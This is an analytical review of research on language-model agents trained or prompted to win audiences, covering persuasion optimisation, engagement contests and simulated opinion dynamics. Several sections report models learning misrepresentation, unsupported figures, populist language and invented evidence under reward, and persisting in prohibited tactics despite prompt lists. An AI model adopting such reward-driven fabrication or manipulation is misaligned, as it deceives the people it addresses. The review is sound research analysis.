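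Platforms complicate this further by deciding which posts people see. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models an advertising-funded platform that allocates attention among creators and gives none to those below a threshold of ability. An agent on such a platform has to meet the platform's ranking criteria before it can win supporters.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested the effect of the ranking system. They showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political stances. Participants picked one article to read and said whether they would like or share it. Under one system, everyone saw the same list and only clicks raised an article's rank. Under the other, left, centre and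 right users had separate lists, and a like or share counted 100 times as much as a click. The table gives the average rank of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Separate, left users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Separate, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
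| Separate, right users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The shared list clearly favoured the centre. Under the other system, left and right users clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side. This is partly because people with extreme views are more active. In an earlier test with 432 people, those with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else. Extreme users therefore had more influence on the ranking, since a click from one of them was worth about 50 points on average, compared with 31 to 41 for a click from anyone else.

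Even so, an agent writing for this system would not always do best at the extreme. Extreme articles ranked highest among users on the right, but moderate articles ranked highest among users on the left. The experiment changed the separate lists and the reward for likes at the same time, though in the researchers' simulations, separating the lists had the larger effect. Because the articles were fixed, the experiment measured what people read, not how writers would respond.

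By contrast, in a simulation in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), posts that went viral were almost always neutral or nearly so, and they reduced polarisation. This is compatible with the experiment. Offending nobody helps a post that has to spread through the whole population, just as it helped the centrist articles on the shared list, but it is unnecessary for a post that only has to succeed within one political group.

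### What removing a safety constraint changes

Developers limit the political positions their models take. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), OpenAI instructs its models not to have a political agenda and Anthropic publishes a score for even-handedness, while xAI has stated a political aim for its model, Grok. The limits vary widely in practice. *POW* (2025) tested 27 language models and found that the political positions each would express covered between 1 and 67 per cent of the space of possible positions.

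In the models above, such a constraint limits the positions a candidate may take. Removing it adds new positions without changing the payoffs of the old ones, as long as rivals don't move. An agent therefore moves only if one of the new positions has a higher payoff than the best of the old ones.

Suppose a safety rule keeps both candidates between 0.3 and 0.7, in the electorate of 40, 20 and 40 per cent.

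| Furthest candidate that voters accept | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 away | 0.4 and 0.6, with 50% each | No change |
| 0.1 away | Both at 0.5, with 10% each | One near each camp, with 40% each |

If voters accept candidates up to 0.3 away, the rule has no effect, because neither candidate wants to go beyond it. If voters accept only candidates within 0.1, the rule keeps both candidates away from four-fifths of the electorate, and they move to the camps once it is removed. Someone who observed only the first group of voters might conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

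Freeing one agent can also change the others' payoffs. With a limit of 0.1, if only one candidate may leave the centre, it moves to a camp and gets 40 per cent of the vote. The other candidate, now alone in the centre, doubles its share to 20 per cent. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) describes a related effect on social media, where removing toxic posts increases the reach of the remaining ones because fewer posts compete for readers.

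Allowing more positions can create new equilibria even when the old one survives, so agents might end up elsewhere although none would gain by being the only one to leave the old equilibrium. Many safety rules also concern falsehood or abuse rather than political position. Removing such a rule gives an agent new ways to argue for any position, and leads to more extreme positions only if those methods win more supporters for extreme positions than for moderate ones.

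### What to find out about an audience

Researchers who test agents on simulated voters settle many of these matters themselves, for instance by deciding whether a voter may abstain. With a real audience, an analyst has to find out:

- where people stand, counting those whose likes or shares carry more weight accordingly;
- how quickly their support falls as an agent moves away from them, especially among people who are close to losing interest;
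- whether they can support several agents at once, and whether more extreme alternatives are available to them;
- whether they all see the same ranking or separate ones for each political group;
- whether they would still believe an agent that changed sides.

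## What happens when models are trained or prompted to win an audience

A developer can train an agent to win supporters without working out which positions the audience will accept, by collecting pairs of messages, recording which ones people prefer, and training the model to write more like those. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method already used for Facebook adverts, with a reward based on how earlier adverts performed. It is cheaper to skip the training and tell the agent in its prompt to win as much support as it can.

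### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models had three tasks:

- write a sales pitch from an Amazon product description;
- write a short campaign speech from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress;
- write a social media post about a news article.

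Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts contained instructions to write persuasively but stick to the source. The social media prompt called for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

The audience was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters, including film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

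El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source, with some reasoning before each. The audience votes, the researchers discard the loser, and the model trains on the winner. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_RFT = −log π(m_y | a), averaged over the source texts.

Here a is the source text, m_y is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability the model assigns to it. A smaller loss means the model is more likely to write the winning message.

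The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2), with the same averaging.

The sum runs over the 20 characters, t_i is what character i thought, and λ, the weight of this extra term, is 1. Unlike a vote, which shows only which message won, a comment may identify the sentence that made it win.

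Both messages in each training pair came from the same model and promoted the same product, candidate or story, so the models never trained against a rival that was also adapting. They learned which of their own messages the audience preferred, and faced another model only in testing.

### What changed after training

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, in per cent. An even contest would give 50.

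| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1 | 50.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Elections | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media | 55.4 | 57.5 | 52.8 | 52.4 |

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check every test message for harmful content. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets. "Unsupported numbers" are figures that do not appear in the source. El and Zou call these disinformation.

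| Content | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 (+57.1%) | 1.3 (+39.6%) | 2.3 | 2.4 (+5.7%) | 2.6 (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 (+12.5%) | 29.9 (+11.9%) | 23.0 | 24.5 (+6.2%) | 25.0 (+8.5%) |
| Elections: unsupported numbers | 5.7 | 7.0 (+22.3%) | 7.2 (+26.8%) | 5.1 | 6.4 (+26.2%) | 6.4 (+26.2%) |
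| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 (+5.6%) | 1.9 (+16.3%) | 1.0 | 1.2 (+26.5%) | 1.4 (+39.8%) |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | 1.7 | 4.0 (+139.2%) | 4.8 (+188.6%) | 7.8 | 6.6 (−14.7%) | 5.5 (−28.9%) |

Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The largest relative increases were in rare behaviour. For example, the 188.6 per cent rise in Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers was an increase from about 17 of 1,024 posts to 49. Under text feedback, the number of Llama's posts with this problem fell from about 80 to 57, even though the trained model won more likes. Of the five behaviours, only populist language was common, and its rise in Qwen's speeches under rejection fine-tuning amounts to about 34 more speeches.

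The abstract combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, from Llama under rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama under text feedback. In the rejection fine-tuning run, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populist language. In the run where Llama gained those votes, its own increases were 26.2 and 8.5 per cent. The social media figures all come from one run, Qwen with text feedback, but the abstract omits Llama's improvement. The same figures appear in the abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

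Correct pairing also weakens the link between winning and deceiving. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches sold no better, but misrepresentation rose by more than half. Llama had the largest sales gain in that task, yet its misrepresentation barely changed. El and Zou report strong positive correlations between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each model has only three versions per task, so each correlation uses at most three data points. Training another copy on messages picked at random from each pair could test whether the audience's choices caused the harm.

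El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more often in every task. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in all four runs, the latter by 14 to 25 per cent. The other harms did not reliably increase. Unsupported numbers in speeches were unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

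The second experiment also gives a rough idea of the noise. The untrained models write without knowing anything about the audience, so their rates should differ between the experiments only by chance. Untrained Llama used populist language in 23.0 per cent of speeches in the first experiment and 20.9 per cent in the second. That gap of about 2.1 points is larger than either of Llama's increases in the table. The main evidence that training increased populist language is therefore that it rose in all eight comparisons.

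### Populist language and extreme positions

GPT-4o was instructed to detect populism by checking whether a speech used charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". For disinformation, it was instructed to check only for numbers missing from the source, so it would miss false claims without numbers and flag true statistics from elsewhere. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 texts for each kind of content except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

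None of these checks measured extremity. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model's speech calls the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions attack "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new wording is more hostile to opponents, but a candidate could use it without changing any policy. To test for extremity, raters could place speeches from before and after training on a left–right scale and compare their distances from the centre.

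The experiment also gave the models little reason to take extreme positions. Each speech had to match a fixed biography, every voter had to choose one of two messages, and training kept the message that most voters chose. Under those conditions, the median voter theorem predicts centrist positions. Different speeches might have done better if voters could have abstained.

Another limitation is that the voters were a language model. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text in a style like its own. They tested this for sales by showing people 49 pairs of pitches, each with one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama after text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation.

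El and Zou calculate that this result is 3.8 standard errors from an even split, treating all 925 answers as independent. But the answers came from 38 people who each judged about half of the 49 pairs. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the figure would fall to about 2.3, still above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the sales gain probably carries over to people. El and Zou did not test the speeches on people, so there is no evidence that real voters would reward the populist language the models learned.

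They also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media jobs.

### Later experiments on winning people over

No independent group appears to have published a replication of *Moloch's Bargain*. The follow-up closest in method, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models to persuade a single listener. The model played a prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and could use only the evidence on file. After each of three exchanges, a larger Qwen model playing a juror gave the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

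With a juror who started at 10 per cent, the 8-billion-weight prosecutor raised the probability by 37 points before training and 86 points after. Invented evidence increased from about one claim per trial to more than six. The increase was smaller with a juror who started at 50 per cent. After training, 73 per cent of those trials contained invented evidence, compared with nearly all trials with the juror who started at 10 per cent. The trained models also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

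The prosecutor had no opponent, so a model can learn to fabricate without competition if it is simply rewarded for changing someone's mind. Across 8,800 trials, misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward did not favour it over invention. When the researchers subtracted points for prohibited tactics, those tactics became less than half as common, and the gains in persuasion were much smaller.

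The models seem to have invented some claims by mistake. Wei and colleagues asked them whether their invented claims were true, and found that the models became worse at recognising these claims as invented as training went on. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims worked almost perfectly but hardly reduced their use of prohibited tactics.

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used real people's votes instead of a simulated audience. They trained a small model to predict which Reddit comments would score well compared with the comment they answered, and it was right about 71 per cent of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models. In one version of the training, the models replied to ordinary chat messages, and in the other, to Reddit conversations.

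Factual accuracy fell in both versions, so the reward itself seems to favour inaccurate answers. Toxicity generally fell when the models trained on ordinary chats, but training on Reddit conversations raised it in some models and lowered it in others. The Reddit text may therefore have contributed more to toxicity than the reward did. A reward for popularity can make a model less accurate without making it more abusive, but neither result shows whether the model's political positions changed.

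El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may become more realistic as AI assistants start shopping for people. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulated a market in which platforms recommend products to a buyer's AI agent. When platforms presented the same product to the agent in different styles, the exaggerated version won 79.7 per cent of the time. Such a market would select for exaggeration even if no developer trained a model to exaggerate.

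### Contests without any training

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, ran a contest in which the models' weights stayed fixed. In each of ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 each wrote a tweet meant to attract engagement. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all four copies used it as the starting point for their next tweet.

The researchers scored each tweet for toxicity and compared every pair of rounds within a run. A run counted as rising if the later tweet was more toxic more often than it was less toxic. If toxicity only fluctuated at random, about half the runs would count as rising. The table compares the contest with a version in which a single agent kept revising its own tweet.

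| Model | Rising runs, single agent | Rising runs, four competing agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-4's tweets tended to become more toxic during the contest, while the trend for GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant. But toxicity rose at least as often when an agent worked alone, so these results don't suggest that competition made it worse. Repeatedly rewriting a tweet to make it more engaging seems to be enough to increase its toxicity.

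Even the pursuit of engagement may not fully explain the rise in toxicity. *LCO* didn't compare these agents with ones that rewrote a tweet ten times for some other purpose. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that models imitating social media users mostly wrote replies more toxic than those users' typical posts. If models exaggerate what they copy, toxicity could build up over ten rounds of copying whatever the goal. The measure also counts only how many runs became more toxic, not by how much, and it doesn't cover extremity.

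*Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025) comes closer to measuring extremity, because its audience members hold positions on a scale from −1 to 1. One agent spread misinformation and another argued against it for 100 rounds. After each round, the agents learned what share of followers they had gained or lost. The simulation represented each of the 50 audience members as a number, rather than a language model, and updated it by a formula. The experiment tested whether the agents' contest would polarise an audience. It could not show whether the agents would choose extreme positions themselves, because their sides were assigned.

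Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinion, rose with μ, a threshold that the paper calls confirmation bias. It reached about 40 per cent at a μ of 0.3, 70 per cent at 0.7 and 80 per cent at 0.9. At the highest setting, nearly 90 per cent of the audience ended up firmly on one side.

One problem with this result is that μ is called "confirmation bias". Two audience members influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than μ, so a higher μ means that people respond to a wider range of views, which is the opposite of confirmation bias as most people understand it.

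The other problem is the formula. If person n influences person m, the paper gives m's new opinion as

O_m + μ(O_m − O_n).

If m is at 0.4, n is at 0.2 and μ is 0.7, the formula moves m to 0.54, further from n. The usual version of this model has O_n − O_m in the brackets and would move m to 0.26, closer to n. If the simulation used the formula as printed, people push each other apart, and a higher μ makes more pairs do this, and more strongly. The audience would then polarise whatever the agents wrote. Qasmi and colleagues do not report a run without the agents, which would have shown how much polarisation the formula produces by itself.

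*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, ran a similar contest and included a comparison without a campaign. It replaced the earlier study's numerical audience with 30 language-model agents who read one another's posts and rewrote their own opinions. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 campaigned for and against eight claims with equal budgets. Opinions became more alike even without a campaign, with their variance falling by 29 to 45 per cent, and the variance fell further when the campaigners competed.

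The campaigners did not always argue for their assigned side. When one had to argue that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, 97 per cent of its messages said that the claim was false. The agent assigned to oppose the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths supported the claim in 58 per cent of its messages. Training still determined what these agents argued, even though they had a clear instruction and a rival. On contested claims, such as whether remote work lowers productivity, they mostly did as instructed.

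Changing the audience also changed the game's equilibria. In Nasim and Fay's game, two sides argued for and against the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, and each could spend its budget early, late or evenly. With a numerical audience, the only equilibrium in fixed schedules was for both sides to spend late. With language-model agents there appeared to be none, because the side arguing for the claim did better when the two sides spent at different times and its opponent did better when they spent at the same time. The estimates are uncertain, but 81 per cent of resamples of the data also had no such equilibrium. An analyst who used the numerical audience to forecast when campaigners would spend could easily have been wrong.

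### Changing the weights compared with stating a payoff

El and Zou's experiment isolates the effect of training because the trained and untrained models had the same prompts. Every version was told to win likes or votes, so the experiment does not show what that instruction contributed. The engagement contest does not isolate the effect of training or of the goal, because the models' weights never changed and every agent had the same goal.

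In Wei and colleagues' partial comparison of prompts and training, untrained models used 6 to 14 per cent fewer prohibited tactics when the prompt listed which tactics were permitted and prohibited. After training on the juror's belief, the models went back to the prohibited tactics despite the list, and sometimes noted in their written reasoning which tactics it ruled out. In the single-agent version of Wan and colleagues' task, where no training worked against the prompt, asking GPT-4 to list possible harms before writing cut the share of rising runs from 76 to 42 per cent. A prompt can therefore restrain a model considerably, but less so once training has rewarded the prohibited behaviour.

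*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison with human audiences. In its experiments, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. The largest gains in persuasiveness were 51 per cent from post-training and 27 per cent from prompting. Where either method increased persuasion, factual accuracy fell. However, a prompt that makes a model more persuasive differs from one that promises it a payoff, and the experiments measured how far people's views moved, not how extreme the models' positions were.

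Training therefore probably affects how persuasive a model is and how much it invents more than stating a payoff does. The effects of training can also carry over to other tasks, as they did with the trained prosecutors. None of these experiments compares how training and a stated payoff affect the extremity of a model's positions. A suitable test would use an audience that rewards extreme positions, such as one whose members abstain unless an agent's position is close to their own. Researchers would train one copy of a model on that audience's votes and leave another untrained, then test each with and without the promise of a point per supporter, scoring every message on a fixed opinion scale. The agents would also need to be free to choose their own positions, unlike El and Zou's candidates and Qasmi and colleagues' campaigners.

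## Whether interacting agents moderate or polarise without such rewards

A test of that kind also needs a baseline without rewards, because agents' positions may move anyway. A reward would have to overcome any drift toward the middle before it could make agents extreme, and if a group drifts apart on its own, an experimenter could mistake that for an effect of the reward.

Moderation, consensus and polarisation are easy to confuse. Suppose half of a group stands at −0.4 and half at 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. If everyone moves to 0, the group has moderated and reached consensus. If everyone moves to 0.8, it has reached consensus but become more extreme. If one half moves to −0.8 and the other to 0.8, it has polarised. Many studies report only the spread (the standard deviation of the positions), which starts at 0.4 in this example and ends at 0, 0 and 0.8 in the three cases. A fall in spread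 shows that the agents agree more, but their final positions are also needed to tell whether they moderated.

### Ten agents and twenty rounds

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides the most careful baseline so far. Ten copies of one model discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles. Each had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and the personas' starting positions were evenly spaced from −0.8 (against subsidies) to 0.8 (in favour). In each of twenty rounds, every agent read what the others had written in the previous round, wrote its own statement, and then rated six survey items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

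Three of the items favour subsidies and three oppose them, and the scoring reverses the opposing ones. With equal weights, an agent that answers 6 to the favourable items and 2 to the others scores about 0.67, while an agent that answers 6 to everything scores 0. An agent that agrees with every item would therefore score as a centrist, but only 1 to 1.5 per cent of surveys had the same answer to every item.

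The researchers also ran a control without discussion. The agents had the same personas, took the same survey twenty times and saw their own earlier answers, but they neither wrote nor read statements. The table shows the final spread for each model, from a starting spread of 0.47. Four figures in the no-discussion column are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

| Model | Discussion | No discussion | Discussion with group identities |
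|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Every model's agents agreed more after discussion than at the start. Nasim and Fay's simulated audiences also grew more alike when nobody was campaigning. But discussion doesn't explain all of the increase in agreement, and it explains none of it for Claude Opus 5, whose agents converged just as far without it. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when left alone, and discussion prevented this. Claude Sonnet 5's agents ended up further apart with discussion than without it. The control removes both reading and writing, so it can't separate their effects.

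The agents did not always agree on the centre. In the formula that best fits Gemini's discussions, every agent moves towards −0.29, which is mildly against subsidies. The average starting position was about 0.44 from the centre, so a group that settled at −0.29 would be more moderate than before but would still favour one side.

The last column of the table covers runs in which each agent had a label for the side it started on, heard what each group thought, and gave more weight to its own group. GPT-4.1's spread rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe as outright polarisation. The spread did grow, but GPT-4.1's agents spread slightly further with no discussion, so the labels may only have cancelled the moderating effect that discussion usually has. The labels had more effect on the two newer Claude models, whose agents kept more of their disagreement than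 they did in ordinary discussion or alone. Only GPT-4.1 finished with a wider spread than it started with.

Stronger personas had a similar effect. The researchers wrote personas for five firm supporters, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, and five firm opponents, and placed them no further than 0.7 from the centre. They tested five of the six models this way.

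| Model | Final spread, discussion | Final spread, no discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for all twenty rounds. With discussion, four in ten of Claude Opus 5's agents left their side. Half of those crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably finished exactly in the middle. GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved outward, from 0.67 to 0.91, but discussion probably didn't make them more extreme, since GPT-4.1's camps were even further apart in the control, where agents never heard from anyone.

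Letting GPT-4.1 agents choose whom to listen to also preserved disagreement. They mostly chose agents with similar views and finished with a spread of 0.44. GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference and converged as usual.

Finally, the researchers started every agent at 0 with a persona that favoured neither side. After thirty rounds the spread was about 0.03, whether agents heard everyone or chose whom to hear, and no population split into camps. Two stronger treatments, applied to agents that started with different views, also failed to polarise any model. In one, each agent listened only to the peer it found most compelling.

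The differences between models carried over to a second topic, a four-day working week, in roughly the same order. Both topics are economic policies, though, and every group consisted of copies of one model. A real platform would mix models, and agents that change position easily might then move towards those that don't.

### Whether discussion pushes groups outward

Discussion among people, by contrast, often makes a group's views more extreme. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had people rate their opinions, discuss them until they agreed, and rate them again. The groups moved further in the direction they already favoured, an effect known as group polarisation. The name is confusing because the members' views move closer together even as the group shifts.

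Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in language models in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, an average of 1.5, and talked until they agreed. In twelve preliminary runs, their agreed position was on average 0.58 points closer to the centre than their starting average. Human groups would be expected to move away from the centre.

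The larger follow-up test gave a weaker result. Across 24 versions of the experiment, with three models and varied wording, members' individual ratings after discussion averaged 0.09 points closer to the centre. The standard deviation across versions was 0.56, so the standard error is about 0.11 and the true shift could easily be zero. One wording of the agents' profiles gave a shift of 0.44 points by itself. The evidence that these agents do not move away from the centre is therefore much better than the evidence that they move towards it.

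In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2. The agents seem to have compromised, but a compromise among people who all lean one way still leans that way. If the group's average stays at 1.5, the group has moved no closer to the centre of the scale.

Liu and colleagues then added sentences to the agents' profiles that theories of group polarisation suggest would make groups more extreme. Telling agents that they would rather say what they think than land in the middle made the discussions two and a half times as long but did not change the ratings. None of the four sentences expected to increase polarisation reliably did so. The only reliable effect on ratings came from a sentence about not wanting to hold the group up, which moved them 0.23 points towards the centre.

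### Consensus on the facts, or on the wording

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already found consensus far from the centre. Ten GPT-3.5 agents played people with different backgrounds, whose starting opinions were spread evenly from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. All 15 topics were questions with known answers, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy.

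When the claim was false, the agents' average opinion fell from 0 to −1.33, and their spread fell from 1.49 to 0.60. Their average distance from the centre was 1.2 at the start. It must have been at least 1.33 at the end, because a group's average distance from the centre can't be smaller than the distance between its average opinion and the centre. The agents therefore moved closer together but also became slightly more extreme. Strong disagreement was also the correct response, since the claim was false.

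The drift towards accuracy was strong enough to overturn a unanimous error. When all ten agents began by strongly believing that global warming is a hoax, their average still ended at −1.3. The drift was weaker when the claim was true: ten agents who strongly denied that global warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues also questioned agents repeatedly without letting them interact, and these agents drifted towards the facts too. Much of the movement therefore came from the model rather than from the tweets.

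The researchers stopped the convergence by telling agents to believe only information that supported their existing views. With that instruction, the final spread of views was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, about the same as at the start. As in the later study of electric-vehicle subsidies, the instruction preserved differences that the researchers had given the agents.

Agents discussing a factual question have an obvious answer to converge on. To avoid this, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship once all its planks have been replaced. The 140 agents ran small models from Mistral or Meta. In each conversation, one agent tried to persuade another, which could then keep its opinion or move one step towards or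 away from the persuader's on a seven-step scale.

The agents came to agree with whichever statement the researchers asked about, that the ship is the same or that it is different, so populations reached opposite conclusions depending only on the statement used. This happened both when opinions were evenly spread at the start and when half the agents began at each extreme. Neutral opinions disappeared along with opposing ones, so the agents didn't settle on a moderate view.

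There was one exception. When all the agents began by disagreeing, most of them strongly, the Mistral agents still moved to agreement but the Llama agents did not. With the second statement, the number of Llama agents who strongly disagreed grew.

The study used small models. It also gave the agents only one statement to agree or disagree with, so its results can't distinguish an opinion about ships from a tendency to agree. A survey with reversed items, like the one on electric vehicles, would have shown the difference. An experiment that rewards agents for winning supporters also needs reversed items, because a group that has learned to agree with whatever statement it is shown could appear to have moved to an extreme.

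### When agents follow a majority

Agents that follow one another can also settle on an opinion that none of them would have chosen alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions, such as gun control and gun ownership as a right. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of every other agent's opinion and picked one of the two. It had no persona, memory or record of its own previous choice. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

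Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. In nearly all cases, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is a curve that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is its own leaning, positive if it favours the first opinion.

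With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. Each such choice makes other agents more likely to pick it too, and about 99 per cent of the group ends up holding it. But if 95 per cent of the group start with the second opinion, an agent picks the first only about 6 per cent of the time. The group then settles with roughly 94 per cent holding the second opinion, although it would have settled on the first from an even split.

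A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

With β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a model with a leaning of 0.3 would recover from the same start. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model disfavours. The formula correctly distinguished the opinion pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

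For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, over 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell below the limit, compared with about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, Gemma's agents always settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 90 per cent started in favour of biological sex, the group nearly always stayed with it. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, Gemma's agents settled on renewables whatever the starting split.

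Agents with fixed opinions can produce the lopsided start. When the researchers added 35 of them on the biological-sex side to a group of 50 Gemma agents, the group moved to that side and stayed there after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with fixed opinions had no lasting effect. For some pairs, a minority of under 10 per cent was enough to move the group.

The paper calls a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. Such a result is not necessarily harmful, and it doesn't show extremity, because a choice between two options has no centre. The experiment probably also overstates how readily agents with an established character would follow a crowd, since agents with no memory or persona have little to go on except the list of others' opinions. GPT-4.1's committed personas, for example, kept to their sides through twenty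 rounds of argument.

### A few agents who never move

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, put stubborn agents into a larger society of 104 agents, each connected to about six others. In a simulated congressional election, all the agents rated their own attitudes on six seven-point scales, such as willingness to share claims that the election was rigged or to join movements against the political system. Five of the agents were extremists, instructed to hold fixed views at the end of each scale and to spread claims that the election was rigged.

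With GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, the ordinary agents moved 2.7 to 2.8 points towards the extremists, about two-thirds of the distance, and nearly all of that movement happened in the first round. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they moved 2.5 points in the first round but then went most of the way back, finishing 0.7 points from where they started.

In a simulated financial crisis, ordinary DeepSeek agents moved about as far with one extremist (2.79 points) as with five (2.80) or ten (2.76). Chen and colleagues take this to mean that a single extremist is nearly enough for the full effect, but something other than the extremists may have caused much of the change. They measured the change from a survey taken before the agents interacted, and did not test how far the same agents moved when they interacted without extremists. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' control shows that agents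 can move a long way just from answering the same questions repeatedly. A story about failing banks might also alarm agents even with no extremists present.

In a third scenario, a simulated epidemic, ordinary agents moved about 3 points towards refusing vaccines and masks and distrusting experts. This shift is harder to explain away, because Chuang and colleagues' agents had drifted towards scientific consensus when left to themselves. The extremists' messages are therefore the most likely cause of such a large movement in the opposite direction.

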